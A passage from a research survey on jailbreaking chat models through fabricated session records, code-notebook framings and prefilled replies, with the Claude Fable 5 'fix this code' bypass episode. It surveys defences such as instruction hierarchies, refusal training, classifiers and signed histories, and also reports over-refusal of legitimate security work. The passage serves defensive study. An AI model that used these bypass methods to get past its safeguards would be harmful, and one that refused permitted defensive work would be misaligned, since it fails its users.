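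Both studies allowed repeated attempts, which raises their figures. Neither isolates the effect of consistency, because an invented turn in which the model complies is also a precedent. In the CIBER experiments, a fabricated history helped attacks written as ordinary instructions but not those written as descriptions of code. This fits poorly with the idea that models simply follow whatever came before.

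A coding job gives the model real earlier steps to stay consistent with. CybersecAsia reports that a coding assistant rejected the vast majority of direct malicious requests but complied with all of them when researchers spread them over a multi-step workflow. Splitting up a request also makes its purpose harder to recognize at each step, so concealment may explain the result as much as consistency does.

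With the French rule, researchers could separate the two effects by comparing two versions of the notebook with about the same number of English answers. The last English answer would be complete in one version and stop halfway through a list in the other. Any extra English the model wrote in the second version would then come from the unfinished answer.

### Repair

No published experiment seems to have tested repair directly by showing a model a refusal presented as an error and measuring whether the model then complies. The argument for the effect relies on related findings.

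Chat models often back down when someone says they are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that when they questioned several assistants' answers to factual questions, the assistants frequently apologized and abandoned correct answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. Later models may be less prone to changing correct answers than these 2023 models.

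An error message could be more persuasive to a model than a user's doubts. In real programming sessions, an interpreter's error messages are almost always correct, and the programmer nearly always responds by trying to fix the problem. A model that has learned this pattern might try to fix a refusal that is marked as an error. But safety training teaches models to refuse requests they could easily answer, so they may give up a refusal less readily than a factual claim.

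Wu and colleagues' incomplete programs came with error output, but the error was a fault in the program, and the models had not refused anything beforehand. Ackerman and Panickssery's training shows that correcting errors can also help a model follow the rules, because the model learned to treat the earlier bad answers as mistakes to correct.

A direct test with the French rule would use two notebooks, each containing one French answer and one error message. The message would report the use of French as the error in the first notebook and a missing bracket in the second. Since both notebooks contain an error, if the model switched to English more often in the first, the cause would be that French was marked as a fault.

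### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a request to fix something led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, including classifiers that block suspicious requests and outputs. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

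Researchers at Amazon tested the models on open-source code with known security flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then used a manual process with several steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

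This is only weak evidence for the repair effect. The fault was in the code, and nobody presented Fable's refusal as an error. The two requests also differ in their apparent purpose and in the output they ask for. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the refusal came from the model or from a classifier.

Amazon told administration officials about its findings on Thursday, June 11, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), and at least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning. Accounts conflict about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

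At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order applying export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly sent Fable a greeting, and the script lost access at 9:59 p.m. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing the controls cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

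Officials regarded the bypass as a serious safeguard failure. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix it or withdraw the model (*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the export controls once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. However, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* repeated a claim that the bypass had opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company had never refused to fix anything.

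One technical argument for this view is that a model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses, as Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’*. *The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary that strongly disagrees with the government, compares the argument to worrying about a bear that leaves its cage and eats two flowers, where the concern is that the bear can get out, even if the outcome was harmless.

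Moussouris thought Fable had behaved correctly. Defenders need a model that can fix bugs, explain the fixes and write tests for them, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws.

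Anthropic's later tests support its claim about the level of danger. Less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the technique gave access to everything Mythos could do.

But Anthropic also acknowledged that the technique got past a block. Fable's classifiers stop many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. What the Amazon researchers got through fell within that margin and was routine defensive work. The two readings differ mostly on whether it matters more that the safeguard failed or that the work was routine and defensive.

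*The Once and Future Fable* proposes testing the technique on real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos can exploit but weaker models can't. The testers would see whether the technique lets Fable exploit the flaw when they don't know where to look themselves. Success would show that the technique can elicit dangerous abilities, but failure on one piece of code would be less informative because the technique might work on another.

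The government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

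Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, so the fix most hinders the people it should protect. A 99% block rate for one technique is hard to judge without the false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every request to fix code would have an even higher block rate.

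The dispute also showed that there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agent tasks as well as single replies, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could reproduce it. Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its criteria include how much a jailbreak lets someone do that existing tools don't, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same, and high on the second, because the press published the three-word request within a week of Fable's release.

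## Can training make a model keep its rules inside a transcript?

Anthropic trained a separate classifier to block the Amazon technique. The alternative is to train the model itself to keep its rules whatever a request looks like. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, but have mostly tested them on plain requests and chat jailbreaks, not on session records.

### Ranking instructions by role

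Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by the role they come from. System messages come first, then user messages, then tool output, including code interpreter results.

Some training examples contain compatible instructions. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. In other examples the instructions conflict, and the model is trained to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. One of these has a system message with an instruction to list the main verbs in the user's text, and the text contains an instruction to become a greeting bot. The correct reply is "are, output", the main verbs in the user's text.

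Wallace and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether training on the hierarchy would generalize to them. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30% compared with a model fine-tuned without the hierarchy examples. However, according to their appendix, they put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. A model that only gave priority to the highest-ranked message would have obeyed them, so the gain may reflect a more general tendency to refuse. The trained model also did worse on two tests of over-refusal, one with harmless questions about the system message and one with harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

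Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the role at rank i would accept. Working down from the highest rank:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids naming a certain fruit, and a user pastes in a notebook whose next output would name it and asks for only that output. An error message satisfies both instructions, so the model should write one. If the user insists on the actual value, no reply satisfies both, and the model should ignore the demand.

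Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on deliberately easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including the word "kiwi". A short Python program graded each reply. A second model without safety training wrote messages that conflicted with these instructions, tried them on the model in training and revised them. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also became substantially better at resisting fake system messages, which its training hadn't included. Of these tests, that attack is the most similar to a false session record. Paid human attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model.

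The training slightly lowered the model's win rate against o1 in ordinary chat, from 71% to 66%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalizes a violation more heavily when it overrides a more important rule.

A stronger hierarchy also makes labelling mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. If an assistant's software copies an old session record into a system message, the training increases that record's influence on the model.

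### Refusals that can start late

A model can correctly identify which instruction takes priority and still finish an output line it has started, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues tried to correct this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each has a harmful request, the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. A harmless equivalent would be a notebook output that begins "apples, sometimes with" and continues "I can't name fruit."

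They fine-tuned Llama 2 to minimize

α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

where E is an average over the training examples. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse after k harmful tokens. The second keeps its replies y′ to harmless requests x′ as they were. The researchers set α to 0.2. Half the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They used only 256 harmful examples.

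| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model's win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training examples resembled only the supplied openings, but the other attacks also became much less effective. On a second set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks using unusual sampling settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0%. None of these attacks used a code or session format, so it is uncertain whether the model would also break off inside an output cell.

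Training on pairs of better and worse replies can have a similar effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the standard version of this method with one that presents the pairs in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one, averaged over three models.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, apply the idea to code models. They found that these models can comply with a request while their internal state still marks it as harmful, and that an early preference for refusing doesn't always last. Their method, SAFEHOLD, is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. When that data was harmful, SAFEHOLD lowered the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, and raised the score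 on a standard programming test by 10 points. This is evidence that late refusal can work in code models, but SAFEHOLD was tested against harmful training data, not misleading prompts.

### Reasoning about a written policy

The methods so far teach rules through examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text of the rules as well. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system message, collects replies whose private reasoning refers to the policy, and then removes the policy from the system message. Fine-tuning on these replies teaches the model to recall the rules unprompted. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

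Reasoning before answering could help with unfamiliar formats because the model can restate a request in ordinary language before judging it. OpenAI gives the example of a request written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, with an instruction not to print the decoded text. The o1 model decoded the request in its reasoning, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. OpenAI also reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions.

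But reasoning doesn't remove the problem with code. QueryAttack's structured queries still succeeded against o1 on half of a small test set. Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate. Ye and colleagues imitated it to draw harmful answers from o4-mini, a later model in the same series, more than 80% of the time.

Smaller models can learn to reason about policy without reliably acting on that reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on the policy reasoning of larger ones. When a trained model gave an unsafe reply, more than half of eight attempts at the same prompt were often safe. The unsafe replies were also closer to what the model would have written before the training. This suggests that the model keeps its old behaviour alongside the new, as Qi and colleagues found with the later tokens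 of a reply. The tests used chat jailbreaks and included no session records.

### Judging the output instead of the request

A policy can still fail if the model judges a request by its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. Putting a request in a code notebook can make it look equally innocent.

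Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the model for what it writes:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a notebook calls for the name of the fruit in cider, which the model's rule forbids it to give. An output of "apples" has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0. To use invented scores, a bare refusal might earn 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while an output that withholds the name but explains how pressing and fermentation work might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore favours safe answers that are still useful, and the layout of the request doesn't change what counts as safe.

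Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on others. Human reviewers judged its replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 was also safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones, although those two models differ in many other ways. The roughly 9,000 test prompts came from real ChatGPT use, and the results don't separate out prompts in code or session formats.

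Ye and colleagues ran the closest test of an unusual framing. Their imitation reasoning succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on three GPT-5 models. Those rates are well below the rate for o4-mini, but high for models that refused nearly all the same requests when asked plainly.

### Changing how the model represents harm

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduces representation rerouting, which trains a model's internal states directly. It pushes the model's states on harmful text away from the directions they had in the original model. A second part of the training keeps its states on harmless text and refusals roughly as they were. When the researchers left the refusals out of this second part, the model resisted attacks better but lost some of its other abilities.

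The method responds to the harmful content itself, so it could in principle interrupt an output cell as easily as a sentence. The researchers tested it on a harmful reply whose opening they had supplied, and the internal states changed direction as intended. But they also found that the training data affects which kinds of harm trigger the change. A model trained on harmful prose might respond differently to harmful code.

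*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate against these models with an attack that alters the numerical form of the input tokens. The attack requires direct access to the model, which someone typing a notebook into a chat window doesn't have. The result shows that the models can still produce harmful content, but not that a notebook could elicit it.

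### Training on code and tool records

If a model's refusals don't carry over to a format, the obvious remedy is to include that format in the training data. Two comparisons suggest that this is necessary. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites an unpublished test of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all harmful requests for an explanation but fewer of the matching requests for a program. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models got identical prompts and rules with and without tools. Some models followed the rules when they could only reply in text but broke them when they had tools.

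In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained only to resist malicious users became much better at ignoring instructions planted in tool output, but still accepted some malicious results. Models trained on both threats scored highest.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a shift towards training on whole records of an agent's work. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) turn the agent's own failures, including both unsafe actions and needless refusals, into examples of how to repair the mistake. They report 82.6% less harmful compliance than strong existing methods. A notebook that presents a refusal as an error could push a model towards compliance, and these examples use the same sequence of error and correction to teach the opposite. But they come from agents with real, labelled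 tools, and it is unknown whether the lesson carries over to an imitation record inside a user's message.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) combines policy reasoning with a large set of code prompts. About 21,000 of these prompts supply harmless opening code whose natural continuation would contain a security flaw. They are the closest any of the training data comes to an unfinished session, although the aim is more to prevent insecure code than to refuse harmful requests.

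The resulting 32-billion-parameter model gave safe replies to 98.2% of malicious requests in conversations that university teams had designed to break a smaller version. It resisted 87.8% of attempts in an automated attack spread over several turns, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest the lower score may be because their reinforcement learning used only single-turn prompts. A notebook with many cells might expose the same weakness.

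### The cost to ordinary programming

Safety training can teach a model to refuse for the wrong reason. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that harmful training requests also contain harmless features, and a model can learn to refuse when those features appear elsewhere. If every notebook in the training data led to a refusal, the notebook layout could become such a trigger. To prevent this, the training data would also need harmless notebooks in the same layout, with the correct output as the reply.

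Guo and colleagues tested the effect of removing such counterexamples, which in their training data are harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that isn't confidential. Without them, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The model trained without them was therefore worse overall, although it would have ranked higher on robustness alone.

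The PurpCode experiments show that the drawbacks of training can vary widely between methods. They compared PurpCode with SafeCoder, an earlier method for training models to write secure code, by applying both to the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test | Original model | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks, answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
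| Harmless coding requests with security terms, answered with secure code | 83.9% | 51.1% | 97.3% |
| Harmless general questions with alarming words, answered | 86.8% | 23.2% | 96.8% |
| Programming problems solved | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |

PurpCode's advantage depended partly on the design of its reward. During training, the model learned that writing no code always counts as secure. The researchers therefore gave a refusal only 0.8 of the full reward on secure-coding tasks, so that a secure program earned more.

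Refusals are rare in routine software work. *SkillShield* (2026) tests six models on 731 ordinary software-engineering tasks, and none of five existing defences led a model to refuse on safety grounds. Refusals are more common in security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defence competition, in which three models refused 12.2% of requests. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Telling the models that the work was authorized didn't remove the effect. Real terminal records are full of such words, so more training of this kind could make a model refuse genuine sessions while still accepting harmful ones in milder language.

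### A general rule or remembered attacks?

That sensitivity to vocabulary is relevant to a larger dispute about what safety training teaches. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist known attacks mainly by memorizing what they look like, and so also treat genuine requests that look similar as suspicious. In their agent experiment, ordinary injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models, but adding imitation reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. The command was the same in both cases, so the models can't have been resisting it because of its source.

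Wang and colleagues' study of role separation supports this view. Their GPT-3.5 model, trained to prioritise system messages, refused almost as often when the system message gave permission as when the user did. Edelman and colleagues found that training on false structure did not protect against false content.

The best evidence that training can teach a model a general rule comes from Guo and colleagues. They trained a model on tasks about PINs, banned words and output formats, yet it also became safer in realistic conversations about illegal activity and personal data when its system message contained a safety policy. Memorising particular attacks doesn't easily explain that improvement. The model also had to answer when a higher-ranked message allowed it, so refusing everything wouldn't have earned a high score.

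However, in those over-refusal tests the permission always came from the higher-ranked message, so a model could pass by responding to the wording of the permission without checking who gave it. Wang and colleagues' test, which moves the same permission into the user's message, would show whether the model checks the source.

There is also evidence that models represent a message's true role, which training could build on. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports probes that identified a message's role even when its format suggested a different one. Their AUROC was 0.924 for a Qwen model and 0.918 for a Llama model (guessing scores 0.5). A classifier that used only visible features of the text scored 0.508. A model can carry information about the true role and still act on a stronger false cue, so this result contradicts Ye and colleagues less directly than it may seem to.

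Training probably teaches models something broader than a list of attacks, but not yet how to tell reliably who is speaking. Claude Fable 5 resisted nearly all the ready-made obfuscations in a large 2026 test, while injections that imitated a user in both style and structure almost always fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Guo and colleagues found the same limit when they stopped training their model and trained an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose steadily with training.

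## What can prompts, filters and interface rules do from outside the model?

A company that runs a chat model can also put safeguards around it that check requests before the model reads them or replies before the user sees them. They don't change the model's weights, so a developer can update them without retraining the model.

Suppose a quiz website uses a chat model whose system message forbids it to name any fruit, because fruits are the answers to the quiz. A player pastes in the record of a notebook session in which code looks up what cider is made from. The last output is missing, and the player asks for only that. The interface receives the request first, the developer may then change the prompt, and filters can check both the request and the reply.

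### At the interface

The website's software sends each request as a list of messages, including the earlier turns, and gives each message a role. Many services let the customer's software store those turns and send them back each time. Anyone who controls that software can invent a turn in which the assistant broke its rule, like the fabricated histories in the CIBER tests.

The provider can prevent this by keeping the conversation on its own servers and accepting only the new user message. It can also let the customer store the conversation but sign it. After each reply, the server computes

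tag = F(secret key, conversation number, all roles and messages so far)

where F is a cryptographic function whose result nobody can work out without the key. The server returns the tag with the reply, and the customer's software must send the tag and the history back with the next message. The server then repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a word, the tags differ and the server rejects the request. The tag has to cover the roles and the conversation number too. Otherwise, someone could relabel a user's sentence as the assistant's, or copy a genuine reply into a different conversation.

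Both methods interfere with some legitimate uses. Developers sometimes shorten long histories to save money, and OpenAI's rules let them supply assistant messages that the model never wrote. Neither method would stop the quiz player, because the notebook is part of a user message that the player actually sent.

A filter could also delete or rewrite anything in a user message that looks like a role marker. Imitated role markers fooled some of the newer models that Edelman and colleagues tested. However, a notebook's input and output labels aren't role markers, and removing them too would spoil the harmless notebooks that programmers paste in. A programmer who is debugging a chat template also needs the role markers left in. Removing markers doesn't change the text's style, which alone can mislead a model.

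Providers can also limit who may write the start of a reply. Some let a developer send an unfinished assistant message for the model to continue. The developer, instead of the model, then writes the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect.

The remedy is to reject any request that ends with an assistant message. Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, lists OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic (for Claude 4.6) among the providers that do this. In tests through providers that accept such requests, both open and closed models were vulnerable. The check is reliable and takes little compute because it depends only on message labels. But it rules out harmless uses, such as starting a data record for the model to complete. It also wouldn't catch the quiz player, who influences the opening of the model's reply only by asking for the output and nothing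 else.

### In the prompt

A developer can have a model restate the request in plain language before judging it. The player's notebook might become "The user wants to know which fruit cider is made from", which makes it easy to see that the rule applies. Zou and colleagues built a defence of this kind for an attack they already knew, their own QueryAttack. It reduced the attack's success rate by up to 64%, with the best result on one version of GPT-4. Restating also removes misleading style, and in Ye and colleagues' experiment, removing that style made imitation reasoning much less successful.

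If a single model restates, judges and answers the request in one reply, the original record is still in its input and can influence the answer. A safer design would give only the restatement to a second model and answer the request only if that model approves. However, the second model can't judge what the restatement omits, and a summary of a forty-cell notebook might leave out the cell that matters. This design also needs at least one extra model call per request. A model may also analyse the request without answering it, as one Llama model often did with code.

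Another approach is to add examples of refusals to the prompt, but a fixed set may not help against a new attack. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* tested one such attack on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The attack succeeded 53.4% of the time on average with no defence and 40.6% with a fixed set of examples. For Qwen, the fixed examples raised the success rate from 42.9% to 48.0%.

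The paper's alternative is to store a large collection of harmful requests with safe replies, and retrieve those most similar to each new request. With four examples that matched the attack, the average attack success rate fell below 10%. When a new attack appears, developers add examples of it to the collection. For two of the three attacks tested, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the software to retrieve matching examples almost every time, even from a collection of 50,000.

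A notebook's distinctive layout should make matching examples easy to find. But a harmless notebook has the same layout, so it might match them too, and the model would then read several refusals before answering an ordinary programmer. The researchers report no loss of performance on standard tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge, but those tests don't consist of notebook records, so they could miss this problem.

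### What should a filter read?

A safety classifier can screen the request, the reply or both. An input classifier would read the player's notebook before the main model answers. This saves the compute needed to generate a reply, but the classifier has to work out the missing output. An output classifier would receive only the word "apples", which could be an answer to almost anything. A classifier that reads both the request and the reply can detect that the answer breaks the rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's current design, gives a similar reason for judging replies in context. It reports that examining outputs alone had left Anthropic's earlier system vulnerable.

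An early test of whole-conversation classifiers shows how difficult it is to protect a model, even on a single subject. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to stop models from giving detailed help with making a bomb. People judged whether each attack had succeeded, because an automatic judge would have made the test circular. The same judge, used as a filter, would block every answer it counted as harmful.

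The researchers tested five existing classifiers. They calculated how strict each one would have to be to block every successful attack, and what share of harmless requests it would then refuse. They considered a classifier broken if that share was above 5%. None of the five broke on a set of 321 ready-made jailbreaks, but all of them broke when the main model's output used formatting designed to mislead the classifier about what it should evaluate. Blocking that attack would have meant refusing at least 30% of harmless requests. The classifier built on GPT-4o, which had withstood the other attacks tried on it, would have had to refuse every request.

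Many classifiers are language models, so a simulated session that confuses the main model about who is speaking might also confuse the classifier.

Wang and colleagues designed their own classifier with this weakness in mind. Software put the conversation in capital letters, neutralized its special characters and enclosed it in tags with a random identifier that an attacker couldn't predict. GPT-4o then answered a checklist of questions, such as whether the user had asked for instructions. The software blocked the reply if GPT-4o answered yes to any of them. It also blocked the reply if the answers didn't follow the expected format, so an attack that disrupted the checklist would trigger a block.

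The new classifier refused 0.12% of harmless requests. Human testers found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these to improve it. Even so, one of the 321 ready-made jailbreaks consistently got past it. All the models involved are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Screening in two stages

Anthropic has since built classifiers for its public models. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test of the 2025 version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers did not significantly raise the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic.

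*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes instructions for a grading model, which checks whether an answer covers enough of a list of expected topics in useful detail. The grader must also examine text inside nested tags. A similar instruction would be useful for code framings, where the harmful part of an answer may be inside a code block.

The 2026 version has two stages, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. First, a probe checks every exchange using internal states that Claude has already computed, which adds very little computation. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier evaluates both sides of the conversation. The probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, according to a summary from the United Nations University (UNU). The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, so an attacker usually has to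 evade both.

The two-stage system adds about 1% to the computation needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this is 40 times less than running a full classifier on every exchange, which implies that the full classifier would add roughly 40%. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Narrower jailbreaks can still exist in a system that passes this test.

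The researchers trained the probe on internal states from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. A classifier built from the same model labelled the data by degree of harmfulness rather than with a simple yes or no. About a quarter of the available training data was enough. The researchers then compared several systems, each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe alone performed nearly as well as separate classifiers built on smaller models, and combining it with a separate classifier improved robustness.

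A probe might be especially useful against simulated sessions, because models can represent a request as harmful internally and still comply with it. If that signal doesn't depend on layout, a probe could detect harm in a notebook as well as in a conversation. One reason for caution is that Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on types of jailbreak they hadn't been trained on. Anthropic's probe may not share this weakness, because it classifies exchanges as harmful or not, while Kirch and colleagues' probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed.

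### A statistical guarantee

Developers usually choose a classifier's threshold by testing it on known attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, November 2026) describes a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The method scores a conversation after every turn, where a low score means a jailbreak is likely, and stops the conversation when the score falls below the threshold.

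The developer first collects n malicious conversations and labels the turn at which each one becomes harmful. If the aim is to stop a share γ of attacks in time, the developer chooses the least strict threshold for which

number of the n conversations stopped in time ≥ (n + 1) · γ

With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, the right-hand side is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold must stop 55 of the 60.

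This works because a new attack from the same source as the 60 is equally likely to have any rank among the 61 when the conversations are ranked by how strict the threshold must be to stop each one in time. The chance that its rank is 55 or lower is 55/61, or 90.2%.

The formula also sets a minimum number of examples for each target. With 15 conversations and a target of 95%, the threshold would have to stop 15.2 conversations, which is more than there are, so the only way to meet the guarantee is to block everything.

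The guarantee covers the overall mixture of attacks, not each kind separately. If 2% of attacks used notebook records and all of those succeeded, the system could still meet a 90% target. The guarantee also requires new attacks to be exchangeable with the calibration set, which means that shuffling the old and new conversations together would make no statistical difference. When Zhang and colleagues used attack strategies missing from the calibration set, the system met the target in most cases but not all. A new code framing could cause this kind of mismatch.

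The formula does not limit false alarms, so the method is useful only if its scores separate harmful from harmless conversations well. The researchers tested this by setting each system to stop 5% of harmless conversations. The table shows how many malicious conversations still produced a harmful reply that reached the user. "Compliant" means that the researchers prompted the target model to put compliance ahead of safety.

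| Attacks and target model | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, ordinary Gemini model | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Human-written, compliant Gemini model | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Automated, ordinary Gemini model | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Automated, compliant Gemini model | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Automated, ordinary GPT model | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Automated, compliant GPT model | 3.8% | 3.4% |

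The human-written attacks succeeded much more often. People may be better attackers than the automated system. The harmless conversations in those two tests also came from real users, and may have been harder to tell apart from attacks. In either case, a developer who relied only on automated tests would probably overestimate the filter.

Giving a classifier more of the conversation didn't reliably improve it. Llama Guard 3 let through 73.1% of the automated attacks on the compliant Gemini model when it was given the earlier turns, compared with 47.6% when it was given only the latest turn. The earlier turns made little difference on the human-written attacks. A classifier probably needs suitable training to use a long conversation well, and a notebook with many cells would be a hard case.

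Conf-Guard scores a turn by combining an existing classifier's output with a measure of how unusual the turn is. This measure is based on the turn's average distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless ones. If the collection contains only ordinary chat, a harmless notebook may look suspicious. Adding harmless notebooks to the collection should reduce these false alarms, but it may also make a harmful notebook look more normal.

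### False alarms in a million coding requests

Even a very accurate filter can produce more false alarms than correct ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a coding assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter blocks 95 of those. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks and f is its false-positive rate, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

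h · c / (h · c + (1 − h) · f)

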